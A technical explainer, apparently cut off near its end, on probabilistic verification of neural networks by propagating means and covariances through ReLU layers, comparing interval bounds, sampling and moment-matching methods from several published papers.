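# Probabilistic verification of neural networks by covariance propagation, and the independence assumption behind it

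## What a probabilistic certificate for a neural network claims

Probabilistic verification of a neural network means showing that its output has a desired property with high probability when its input is random. The randomness can represent sensor noise, data rounding or environmental disturbances. Covariance propagation is one way to do this. It passes a mean and a covariance, rather than individual inputs, through the network layer by layer, and relies on treating certain quantities as independent or jointly normal. Whether that is good enough depends on exactly what the certificate claims and on how well other methods can support the same claim.

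### The network and its random input

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Layer $k$ applies an affine map to the previous layer's output $a^{k-1}$, forming weighted sums of its entries and adding constants, $z^k = W^k a^{k-1} + b^k$. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative entry with zero, $a^k = \max(0, z^k)$. The entries of $z^k$ are the pre-activations of the layer's neurons, and the entries of $a^k$ are their activations. The chain starts from the input, $a^0 = x$. After $L$ of these hidden layers, a final affine map without a ReLU gives the output $f(x)$. The network's depth is $L$, and a layer's width is its number of neurons, $n$.

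Suppose a neural network classifies handwritten digits. Its input is a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, given as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It outputs a score for each of the ten digits, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Let $x_0$ be an image of a 3 that the network classifies correctly. If we add to each pixel an independent random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, the input becomes random. We call its distribution the input distribution $D$.

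The mean of a random number is its long-run average. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two random numbers is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive when the two tend to be high together and low together. Independent numbers have covariance zero, but dependent numbers can too. For example, if $x$ is normal with mean zero, then $x$ and $x^2$ have covariance zero, even though $x$ determines $x^2$.

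The normal, or Gaussian, distribution is the bell curve, and its mean and variance determine it completely. Several numbers are jointly normal when every weighted sum of them is normal. Their means and covariances then determine their joint distribution, and zero covariance does imply independence. In the example, the first layer's pre-activations are exactly jointly normal because they are weighted sums of normal pixels. The activations are not jointly normal, because a neuron whose pre-activation has mean zero outputs exactly 0 half of the time, which is impossible for a normal distribution with nonzero variance. From the second layer on, the exact distribution has no simple form.

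### The claim

Given a network $f$, an input distribution $D$ and an output region $S$, the problem is to show that

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big(f(x) \in S\big) \ge p.$$

For the noisy 3, $S$ is the set of score lists in which the score for 3 exceeds the other nine. This gives nine conditions of the form "score for 3 minus score for $j$ is positive". Subtracting one row of the last weight matrix from another turns each difference into the single output of an altered network. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, state the problem in this form, as $\Pr(f(x) > 0) \ge p$. A probabilistic certificate is such a claim together with the argument for it. It concerns noise around one image and does not cover the classifier's accuracy on other images or deliberately chosen perturbations.

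A verification method is sound, in Wang and Tsiotras's definition, if every claim it declares true is true. It is complete if it also declares every true claim true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that never certifies anything is sound. Soundness is also always relative to premises. A certificate can be sound for $D$ even if $D$ includes Gaussian noise that produces pixel values below 0 and above 1, which no camera would record. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform.

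Computing the probability exactly is intractable in general. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that the problem is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle, whereas the more familiar class NP involves only deciding whether a solution exists. Every practical method therefore has to compromise.

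### Proofs that cover every input in a set

The older form of verification is non-probabilistic. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the standard definition: given a condition on the input and a condition on the output, decide whether every input that meets the first leads to an output that meets the second, and return either "true" or a counterexample. A proof that the answer is "true" covers every input that meets the input condition, including those an attacker would pick.

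Worst-case verification fits random noise badly. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so the set of possible inputs is the whole space, including pictures of a 7. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) connects worst-case and probabilistic verification by choosing a region that contains the random input with probability $p$. If a worst-case proof covers that region, the output is safe with probability at least $p$.

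For the noisy 3 and $p = 0.99$, the natural region is a ball around $x_0$ with a radius of about 30 standard deviations, or 3.0 in units of pixel brightness. That ball contains images in which eight pixels flip from black to white, since such a change has length $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$. The noise would practically never produce such an image, because eight separate pixels would each have to deviate by ten standard deviations. The proof still has to cover these images, and it fails if even one image in the ball is misclassified, however improbable that image is.

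Such proofs also lose precision as they carry limits through the network. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. If a layer's inputs lie in a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, its pre-activations lie in a box with centre $Wc + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then acts on each limit separately. The limits remain valid at every step, but they become looser than the neurons' true ranges.

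Two layers are enough to see it. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$a_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2 + 3), \quad a_2 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2 + 3), \quad y = a_1 - a_2 + 3.$$

Suppose the claim is that $y$ is positive. Both pre-activations range from 0 to 6, so the ReLUs change nothing and $y = 2x_2 + 3$. This lies between 1 and 5, so the claim is true. Interval arithmetic uses only the two ranges and gives $[0,6] - [0,6] + 3 = [-3, 9]$, which is three times as wide as the true range and leaves the claim undecided. The value −3 is impossible because it would need $a_1 = 0$, which requires $x_1 = -1$, and $a_2 = 6$, which requires $x_1 = 1$.

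Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both neurons depend on $x_1$. A covariance captures some of that dependence. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform on their ranges, $a_1$ and $a_2$ each have variance 5/3 and their covariance is 1, so the variance of $y$ is $5/3 + 5/3 - 2 = 4/3$. Setting the covariance to zero would give 10/3 instead.

The excess multiplies with depth. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analysed layers that are random rotations, with no ReLU. Each layer of width $n$ multiplies the half-width of the interval box by about $0.8\sqrt{n}$, whereas the tightest possible box grows by that factor only once, however many layers follow. At width 500 the factor is about 18, so after three layers the interval bounds are roughly 320 times too wide. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao,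 Müller and colleagues, 2023) found the same factor for two linear layers with independent Gaussian weights and 500 neurons between them, where the tightest box is on average 0.056 times, or about 1/18, the size of the interval box.

These networks are random. Trained networks behave better if interval bounds were part of their training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mao and colleagues trained one network on images perturbed to raise its loss, and measured a ratio of 0.001 between the tightest box and the interval box. The same architecture, trained to improve its interval bounds, reached 0.803, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 81.2% to 63.0%.

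Tighter methods of computing the bounds recover part of the loss. Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic, which writes every neuron as a weighted sum of the original input variables. It would have found the exact range in the example above, 1 to 5, and it over-approximates only at ReLUs whose input can be either positive or negative. Their implementation also bounds the computer's rounding errors, which too few implementations do. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes another option, solving an optimisation problem to find each pre-activation's limits. Both methods need more computation, and neither changes the kind of claim being made.

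### Bounds from samples

Sampling ignores the weights. Draw $N$ noisy copies of the 3, run each through the classifier and count the failures. Suppose there are none. If the true failure rate is $q$, a clean run of $N$ has probability $(1-q)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean run at the 95% level:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

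because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians know this as the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication and were inclined to report its rate as zero. It's accurate even for small samples: for 20 patients the rule gives 15% and the exact calculation 14%.

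For ordinary failure rates, sampling is hard to improve on. If 300 random samples produce no failures, we can claim with 95% confidence that the property holds at least 99% of the time, regardless of the network's architecture, depth or input size. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes about 690 samples, because the 3 in the bound becomes 6.9.

Rarer failures take more forward passes to certify. Certifying a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion passes without a single failure. If the true rate is one in a billion, that many passes will contain three failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is only one in twenty. The true rate has to be well below the certified one before the test is likely to succeed.

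The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure. If the true failure rate is above the limit, at most one run in twenty will wrongly indicate that it is below. Boetius and colleagues call verifiers of this type "probably sound" and reserve "sound" for those whose bounds hold with certainty.

### Estimates and bounds from the weights

The remaining option is to compute the probability, or something close to it, from the weights and the input distribution. Such calculations can look similar but differ completely in what they guarantee.

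Some methods produce bounds on the probability of a safe output. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into boxes and applies a worst-case method to each. The total Gaussian probability of the boxes it proves safe is a lower bound, and one minus the total for the boxes it proves unsafe is an upper bound. If the undecided boxes hold 4% of the probability, the bounds are four percentage points apart. They are still correct, but the gap may be too wide for them to be useful.

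Other work produces estimates. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a refinement of covariance propagation to estimate the average output of a network with random weights under Gaussian input. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method did better than sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. For networks with polynomial activations instead of ReLU, they also bound the squared error, averaged over the random draw of the weights, as the width grows. A few networks could still have large errors, and the bound does not cover trained networks, so it does not limit the error of the estimate for one particular digit classifier.

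Suppose a calculation puts the probability that the noisy 3 stays a 3 at 0.9999, and the true value is 0.9997. The estimate is off by only 0.0002, but a certificate of "at least 0.9999" would be false, because the classifier fails three times as often as the certificate allows. A crude method that gave "at least 0.9" would produce a correct certificate, though its error would be about five hundred times larger.

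An estimate $\hat p$ of a probability gives a sound lower bound only if it comes with a proof that its error is at most some $e$. The true probability is then at least $\hat p - e$. To certify a low failure rate, $e$ must be smaller than that rate, or the bound is too loose to be useful. Plain covariance propagation gives $\hat p$ without a proven $e$, so its estimate is not a sound bound, however accurate it is.

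## How a mean and a covariance are carried through a layer

In each hidden layer, covariance propagation updates the mean vector and the covariance matrix in two steps, first for the affine map and then for the ReLU. The affine step is exact for any distribution, but the ReLU step is exact only if the pre-activations are jointly normal. They generally are not after the first layer, and nearly all of the method's error comes from the ReLU step.

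### The affine step

Let $\mu_a$ and $\Sigma_a$ be the mean vector and covariance matrix of the previous layer's activations. The pre-activations $z = Wa + b$ then have

$$\mu_z = W\mu_a + b, \qquad \Sigma_z = W\,\Sigma_a W^\top.$$

The first formula holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The second is the same fact applied to products of deviations. For neurons $i$ and $j$ it reads

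$$\operatorname{Cov}(z_i, z_j) = \sum_{k,l} W_{ik} W_{jl} \operatorname{Cov}(a_k, a_l).$$

The constants in $b$ shift the mean but do not affect the covariance. Both formulas hold for any distribution with finite variances. Convolutions are affine too, so the same formulas apply to convolutional layers.

For the noisy 3, the input mean is the clean image $x_0$, and the covariance matrix has 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The covariance of two first-layer pre-activations is therefore 0.01 times the dot product of their weight rows. Although the pixels are independent, the pre-activations of two neurons with similar weights are positively correlated.

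### The ReLU step

Take one pre-activation $z$ that is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $\varphi$ for the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a standard normal number is below $x$. The activation $a = \max(0, z)$ then has

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = (\mu^2 + \sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \mathbb{E}[a]^2.$$

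Here $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ is the probability that the neuron is active, i.e. that $z$ is positive. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the activation has mean 1.083 and variance 0.751. With $\mu = -1$ and the same $\sigma$, it has mean 0.083 and variance 0.068, whereas applying the ReLU to the mean alone would give 0. If $\mu$ is five standard deviations above zero, the ReLU changes almost nothing, and if it is five below, the output is almost always zero.

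The covariance between two activations is harder, because it takes an integral over two correlated variables. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived an exact series for it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation of $z_i$ and $z_j$, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the two are jointly normal, then

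$$\operatorname{Cov}(a_i, a_j) = \sum_{r=1}^{\infty} \frac{\rho^r}{r!} \left(\sigma_i^r\, \frac{\partial^r \mathbb{E}[a_i]}{\partial \mu_i^r}\right)\left(\sigma_j^r\, \frac{\partial^r \mathbb{E}[a_j]}{\partial \mu_j^r}\right).$$

The theorem covers any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, provided its mean and the derivatives of that mean exist. For ReLU, with $h_i = \mu_i/\sigma_i$, the series begins

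$$\sigma_i\sigma_j\left[\rho\,\Phi(h_i)\Phi(h_j) + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\varphi(h_i)\varphi(h_j) + \frac{\rho^3}{6}\,h_i h_j\,\varphi(h_i)\varphi(h_j) + \dots\right].$$

The leading term is easy to interpret. It is the covariance before the ReLU, $\rho\sigma_i\sigma_j$, multiplied by each neuron's probability of being active.

The proof relies on normality in one place. Averaging a function over a normal variable smooths it with a bell curve, and a Fourier transform turns smoothing into multiplication. The transform of the joint bell curve of $z_i$ and $z_j$ is the exponential of a quadratic. Only one term of the quadratic, proportional to $\rho$, involves both neurons. Wright and colleagues expand the exponential of that term in powers of $\rho$. Each power splits into a factor for neuron $i$ and a factor for neuron $j$, and these factors are the derivatives in the series.

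For any other joint distribution, the exponent has further terms from the higher cumulants (statistics of order three and above, all zero for a normal distribution). Two means, two variances and a correlation then do not determine the answer. For example, suppose the input $z$ to a single neuron's ReLU is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, as for a standard normal variable. After the ReLU, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, but the formulas above give 0.399 and 0.341.

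### Two neurons by hand

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be standard normal with correlation 0.5. A ReLU maps them to $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the next layer computes $s = a_1 + a_2$.

Both means are zero, so $\Phi(0) = 1/2$ and $\varphi(0) = 0.399$. Each activation has mean 0.399 and variance $1/2 - 0.399^2 = 0.341$.

The first term of the covariance series is $0.5 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.125$. The second adds $0.125 \times 0.159 = 0.0199$, for a total of 0.1449. The third is zero because it contains the product $h_1h_2$, and the fourth adds 0.0004. The exact value is 0.1453, so the sum of the first two terms matches it when both are rounded to three decimal places.

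The affine step then gives the exact mean of $s$, $2 \times 0.399 = 0.798$, and its exact variance, $0.341 + 0.341 + 2 \times 0.145 = 0.972$.

The correlation between the two neurons has fallen from 0.5 to 0.43. If it had started at −0.5, the covariance would have been −0.105 and the correlation −0.31. ReLU weakens negative correlation more than positive, because outputs that cannot go below zero have less room to move in opposite directions. In the series, this asymmetry comes from the second term, which is positive whatever the sign of $\rho$.

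### Where the Gaussian approximation re-enters

When $s$ passes through another ReLU, its true mean and variance stay at 0.798 and 0.972, because $s$ is never negative. The formulas treat $s$ as a normal variable with these moments, which would sometimes be negative, so they give a mean of 0.915 and a variance of 0.662. The mean is 15% too high and the variance 32% too low, even though the input moments were exact.

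With Gaussian input, the first layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, so the computed output mean and covariance are exact for a network with one hidden layer, as Kuang and Lin (2026) note in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*. From the second hidden layer on, each ReLU step replaces the true distribution of the pre-activations with a Gaussian that has the computed mean and covariance. From the third on, that mean and covariance also contain errors from earlier replacements.

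The usual justification is the central limit theorem. A pre-activation in a wide layer is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms. Such a sum tends towards a normal distribution, whatever the distributions of the individual terms, provided the terms depend only weakly on one another and no small group of them dominates. The sum $s$ has only two terms, so the theorem does not justify treating it as normal.

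*Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) makes the central limit argument explicitly, for "the limit of vanishing correlation between terms". It deals with Bayesian networks, whose weights are random to represent uncertainty about their correct values. Each term of the sum is then an activation multiplied by its own random weight. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the terms are uncorrelated even when the activations are correlated. A verified network has fixed weights, so any dependence among its activations carries over to the terms. The central limit argument is therefore weaker for certificates than for Bayesian networks.

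Their evidence for it is also modest. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on 500 points of a one-dimensional toy problem. At one input they compared the computed distributions of the two outputs with 20,000 samples, before and after training, and judged the agreement "qualitatively excellent".

Wright and colleagues call the central limit justification loose and mention a second one, the principle of maximum entropy. The normal distribution has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so choosing it adds the least further information. This is a reasonable way to choose a distribution when nothing else is known, but it is not evidence that the pre-activations are normally distributed. Their paper lists a theory of when the Gaussian approximation applies among the open research questions.

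### From single variances to exact covariances

Most of the method's history concerns the off-diagonal covariances. Frey and Hinton (1999) were the first to use the mean and variance formulas for ReLU in neural networks, according to Wright and colleagues. Gast and Roth (2018) built on that work to train networks that output a mean and a variance, but they used the diagonal approximation, which propagates each neuron's variance and sets every covariance between neurons to zero.

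Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018) gave a closed formula for the covariance after a ReLU, but only for pre-activations with mean zero. To handle deeper networks, they replaced the network with a piecewise-linear approximation. They used the resulting moments to estimate how often noise would cause an image classifier to make errors.

Wu, Nowozin and colleagues propagated the full covariance matrix for ReLU and the step function. Their covariance formula is approximate. It takes an expression that becomes exact when the means are far from zero and adds a bell-shaped correction near zero.

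The series of Wright and colleagues removed the need for such approximations, although in practice the user has to stop it after a few terms. Kuang and Lin then replaced the series with closed formulas. For ReLU, theirs gives the average product of two activations as

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j] ={}& (\mu_i\mu_j + \rho\sigma_i\sigma_j)\,\Phi_2 + \sigma_i\sigma_j(1-\rho^2)\,\varphi_2 \\
&+ \mu_j\sigma_i\,\varphi(h_i)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{h_j - \rho h_i}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right) + \mu_i\sigma_j\,\varphi(h_j)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{h_i - \rho h_j}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),
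\end{aligned}$$

and subtracting the product of the two means gives the covariance. Here $\Phi_2$ is the probability that both neurons are active, and $\varphi_2$ is the height of the two-dimensional bell curve with correlation $\rho$ at the point $(h_i, h_j)$. In the two-neuron example $\Phi_2 = 1/3$ and $\varphi_2 = 0.184$. Only the first two terms survive, and they give $0.167 + 0.138 - 0.159 = 0.145$ after rounding, as before.

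The exact result still requires some numerical work, because $\Phi_2$ has no elementary formula. Kuang and Lin compute it from a one-dimensional integral, which they approximate using ten points. The ReLU result is less new than the rest of their paper, and they cite a 1990 article by Bengt Muthén on censored normal variables as another way to derive it.

Besides ReLU, their formulas cover the step function, the sine, the S-shaped probit function, and GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. They are also the first to treat residual layers exactly. A residual layer adds a linear function of its input to the activations, $\sigma(Ax + b) + Cx + d$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the activation function. Both parts depend on the same input, so computing the covariance of their sum requires the covariance between an activation and an unmodified input. For ReLU, this equals the covariance before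 the ReLU multiplied by the probability that the neuron is active. In the two-neuron example, $a_1$ and $z_2$ have covariance $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The same method handles connections that skip several layers if the skipped input is appended to the activation vector, which makes the matrices larger.

### How accurate the moments are

Even when the ReLU step is computed exactly, the error from the Gaussian approximation remains. That error has to be measured experimentally, and it helps to separate it from the error caused by truncating the series.

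Wright and colleagues compared the truncated series with numerical integration, using two normal variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.5 and varying both means between −5 and 5. With one term, the largest error in the ReLU covariance was 0.0203, the same as the gap in the two-neuron example ($0.1453 - 0.1250$). With four terms it was 0.0004. The largest error for the approximation of Wu, Nowozin and colleagues was 0.116. The test used only one correlation, and the series converges more slowly for strongly correlated neurons. At correlation 1 and means of zero, four terms leave an error of about 0.005.

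For whole networks, they compared the computed mean and variance of the output with estimates from 75,000 Monte Carlo samples. The first networks had random weights, four or eight layers, and a single output. The fully connected ones had 100 inputs and 100 neurons per hidden layer, and the convolutional ones had 20 by 20 inputs and 10 channels per layer. Each of the 200 repetitions used a new input mean and covariance. The table gives the average and standard deviation, over the repetitions, of the sampled variance divided by the computed variance.

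| Random network | Wright and colleagues | Method of Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 1.010 ± 0.011 | 1.155 ± 0.311 |
| Fully connected, 8 layers | 1.016 ± 0.017 | 1.067 ± 0.419 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 1.007 ± 0.006 | 1.222 ± 0.240 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers | 1.009 ± 0.007 | 1.184 ± 0.347 |

The means agreed to within 0.1% on average. All four variance ratios are above 1, so the computed variance was too small in every kind of network, by roughly 1%. This excess is not sampling noise, because with 200 repetitions the uncertainty of each average in the second column is about 0.001 or less.

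The method might be more accurate on random weights than on trained ones, since training can introduce correlations between weights. Wright and colleagues repeated the test on a convolutional network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It had two convolutional layers with ReLU, each followed by a convolution that shrinks the image, then a layer of 1,024 neurons and the ten scores. Each repetition picked a test image and added Gaussian noise with a random covariance matrix. The variance ratios for the ten scores were between 1.001 and 1.009, compared with 1.38 to 1.73 for the method of Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem, which substantially underestimated the variance. Wright and colleagues' covariances between scores were on average about as accurate as their variances, but with more scatter. The covariances matter for a certificate because the margin between two scores depends on them.

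This is good evidence that the moments can be accurate in a trained network, but it is narrow because the networks are small by current standards and every test concerns noise around one image at a time. Also, a mean and a variance that are correct to 1% do not determine the shape of the distribution, and the probability of failure depends on its tails.

Kuang and Lin tested more architectures and noise levels on a smaller problem. Their 36 networks have three inputs and one output, with either 5 hidden layers of 400 neurons or 20 hidden layers of 100. They ran each network with input variances of 0.01, 1 and 100, for a total of 108 cases. They measured each method's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its result and the normal distribution with the true output mean and variance, which they estimated from about 1.3 million samples. The divergence measures how much two distributions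 differ and is zero when they are identical.

Linearisation replaces the network with its tangent at the mean input. At the largest variance, its median divergence was about 340 times that of exact moment matching. The unscented transform runs a few chosen inputs through the network and fits a normal distribution to the outputs. Two versions of it were worse than moment matching by factors of about 33 and 2,000. At the smallest variance, moment matching still did better than linearisation in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result.

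These ratios only compare methods with one another, so a method can be 340 times better than a poor one and still be inaccurate. The measure also ignores the shape of the output distribution, because it compares two normal distributions. The "trained" networks were fitted to ten random data points, so they are very different from image classifiers.

Kuang and Lin also prove that when the noise is small enough, halving its standard deviation cuts the error of moment matching by a factor of 16, but that of linearisation by only 4. The error is the largest difference between the true and approximate averages of any test function whose first four derivatives are at most 1. The theorem requires activation functions whose first four derivatives are bounded, which excludes ReLU because it has a kink. It also does not cover the probability of landing in an output region, because the function that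 is 1 inside the region and 0 outside has a jump.

Their counterexample shows that exact formulas for the ReLU or step function can still give badly wrong results in a deeper network. Let the first neuron output 2 if a standard normal input is positive and 0 otherwise. A second neuron subtracts 3 and outputs $\alpha$ if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. The first neuron's output is at most 2, so the true final output is always 0. But the first neuron's output has mean 1 and variance 1, and a normal variable with these moments exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. The computed output mean is therefore about $0.023\alpha$, and the error grows without bound as $\alpha$ increases.

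Success in training Bayesian networks is weaker evidence than these direct comparisons. When Wright and colleagues replaced the older approximation with their more accurate covariance in training, the results on nine regression datasets hardly changed. Kuang and Lin explain that training can compensate for systematic errors in the propagated distribution. They instead trained networks by sampling and checked the propagation afterwards on eleven datasets. On the two datasets they highlight, the series became more accurate with each added term up to five, and the closed formula was the most accurate.

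### What a layer costs

For a layer of $n$ neurons, the covariance matrix has $n^2$ entries, and computing $W\Sigma_a W^\top$ takes two $n \times n$ matrix multiplications, or about $2n^3$ elementary multiplications. The ReLU step handles each pair of neurons once, so its number of operations grows only as $n^2$, though each pair requires evaluating several special functions.

For $n = 10{,}000$, the covariance matrix has 100 million entries and occupies 400 megabytes at four bytes per number, while the mean vector occupies 40 kilobytes. The affine step takes about two trillion multiplications, and running one input through the layer takes 100 million. Propagating the covariance through one layer therefore takes as much arithmetic as running 20,000 samples through it, or $2n$ samples in general.

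Convolutional layers reach the memory limit sooner than one would expect from their small number of weights. The first layer of the MNIST network above has $28 \times 28 \times 32 = 25{,}088$ activations, so its full covariance matrix has about 630 million entries and takes up about 2.5 gigabytes.

Running times depend on the hardware. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues found that full covariance propagation took about as long as 300 samples on their graphics processor, at layer sizes they considered practical. The largest layers exhausted its 16 gigabytes of memory. Kuang and Lin timed GeLU networks with residual layers on a laptop. Propagation took 88 milliseconds for the wide architecture and 24 for the deep one, while 65,536 samples took 1.79 and 0.88 seconds. If sampling time is proportional to the number of samples, one propagation takes as long as roughly 3,200 samples in the wide network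 and 1,800 in the deep one.

The standard error of an average over $N$ samples is the output's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{N}$, whatever the input dimension. Kuang and Lin's further claim, that the computation Monte Carlo needs grows exponentially with the input dimension, is therefore hard to accept for the moments of a single output.

It is fairer to compare the two methods using the same amount of arithmetic. If the output is roughly normal, $N$ samples estimate its variance with a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/N}$. In a network of width $n = 100$, equal arithmetic allows $2n = 200$ samples, which give an error of 10%, so covariance propagation is clearly better with its error of 1%. At a width of 10,000, it allows 20,000 samples, which give an error of 1%, so covariance propagation is worth the computation only if its error at that width is below 1%. Whether it is depends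 on how the error changes with width.

### A cheaper rule

*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) avoids the large matrices by simplifying the ReLU step. It passes a pre-activation's mean and variance through unchanged if the mean is zero or positive, and sets both to zero if the mean is negative. This keeps only the leading term of the series above and rounds each neuron's probability of being active to 1 or 0.

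The propagated mean is then just the network's ordinary output at the mean input. The covariance also collapses into a single formula,

$$\Sigma_y = J\,\Sigma_x J^\top,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, taken at the mean input. Computing it costs about as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. For the digit classifier that is ten evaluations, and no hidden layer's covariance matrix ever has to exist. The rule also works for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance to match.

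Petersen and colleagues prove which normal distribution overlaps most with the true output distribution of a single ReLU with normal input, counting a point mass as a normal distribution with zero variance. When the input mean is positive, it is the unchanged input distribution, which matches the true output everywhere above zero and misses only the spike at zero. When the mean is negative, it is a point mass at zero, because the true output is exactly zero more than half of the time.

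But maximizing the overlap does not necessarily give the right moments. In the two-neuron example both means are zero, so the rule passes both variables through unchanged. It gives $s$ a mean of 0 and a variance of $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 3$, while the true values are 0.798 and 0.972. This is an unfavorable case for the rule, since both means are exactly at the kink. When most neurons stay clearly on one side of zero, all the methods in this section nearly agree.

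Petersen and colleagues tested the rule on networks with four ReLU layers, trained to classify iris flowers from four measurements. They used a million samples to approximate the true output distribution. The table gives the overlap between this distribution and the rule's estimate, averaged over ten networks. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match.

| Noise standard deviation | Linearised rule | Moment matching of Wu, Nowozin and colleagues | Normal fitted to 100 samples |
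|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.808 |
| 1 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.738 |
| 10 | 0.758 | 0.703 | 0.674 |
| 1,000 | 0.680 | 0.531 | 0.644 |

This looks like the opposite of Kuang and Lin's finding that linearisation was far worse, but the two comparisons use different measures and different methods. The table reports overlap, which the linearised rule optimises at each ReLU, whereas Kuang and Lin use a divergence that depends only on the output's mean and variance. The moment matching in the table also uses the approximate covariance formula, for which Wright and colleagues found errors of up to 0.116. When compared by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, the two methods in the table were indistinguishable at a noise level of 1.

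Petersen and colleagues also object that moment matching shifts the mean away from the network's ordinary output, and say this causes poor predictions in networks trained without moment matching. The shift is appropriate for a certificate about noisy inputs, because the average output under noise differs from the output at the average input. In Wright and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained in the ordinary way, the propagated means matched the sampled ones to about 0.1%.

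### Layers without a formula

All the moment formulas above assume that each activation depends on a single pre-activation. Several common layers violate this assumption, and others only appear to violate it.

Wright and colleagues list pooling and batch normalisation among the operations that need extensions, while Petersen and colleagues count average pooling and batch normalisation as affine. Each is right for some versions of these operations. Average pooling is affine because it averages a patch of neurons, but max pooling is not, because it takes the largest value in the patch. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron using an average and a spread. In a finished network these are usually stored constants, which makes the layer affine, but during training they are computed from the current batch of data. Layer normalisation, common in language models, is never affine because it computes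 them from the layer's own activations for every input.

An affine map and a ReLU can reproduce max pooling, because the larger of two numbers is $\max(a, b) = a + \max(0, b - a)$, but each comparison adds another Gaussian approximation. Gast and Roth used approximate formulas for the mean and variance of the maximum. Wright and colleagues replaced pooling with convolutions that skip positions, so they verified a network designed to suit the method.

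Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so every output depends on every score. At the end of a classifier, the calculation can stop before the softmax, because softmax doesn't change which score is largest. It can't be skipped inside an attention layer, the core of the transformer networks behind current language models. Attention applies a softmax to products of activations and then multiplies the result by further activations, all of them random and dependent on the same input. Kuang and Lin state that their derivation does not apply to softmax or attention, and that the problem appears to remain open. An attention layer has a Jacobian, so the linearised formula can still produce a covariance for it, but the optimality proof of Petersen and colleagues covers only a single ReLU.

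## From output moments to a region with a stated probability

Covariance propagation ends with a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the network's output. A certificate needs the probability that the output lies in a given region. That probability can differ between distributions with the same mean and covariance. One option is to assume that the output is normal, which gives a precise probability that may be wrong. The other is to use inequalities that hold for every distribution with these moments, but the resulting claims are much weaker.

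### An ellipsoid around the mean

Suppose the output $y$ has $d$ entries. Its squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is

$$Q = (y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu).$$

With one output, $Q$ is the squared deviation from the mean divided by the variance. With several, the output vectors with $Q \le t$ form an ellipsoid centred on $\mu$ that is longer in directions where the output varies more.

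If $y$ is jointly normal, a change of coordinates turns it into $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and $Q$ is the sum of their squares. This sum has a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. If $\chi^2_{d,p}$ is the value that such a sum stays below with probability $p$, then

$$\Pr\big(Q \le \chi^2_{d,p}\big) = p.$$

For ten outputs and $p = 0.99$, the squared radius $\chi^2_{d,p}$ is 23.2.

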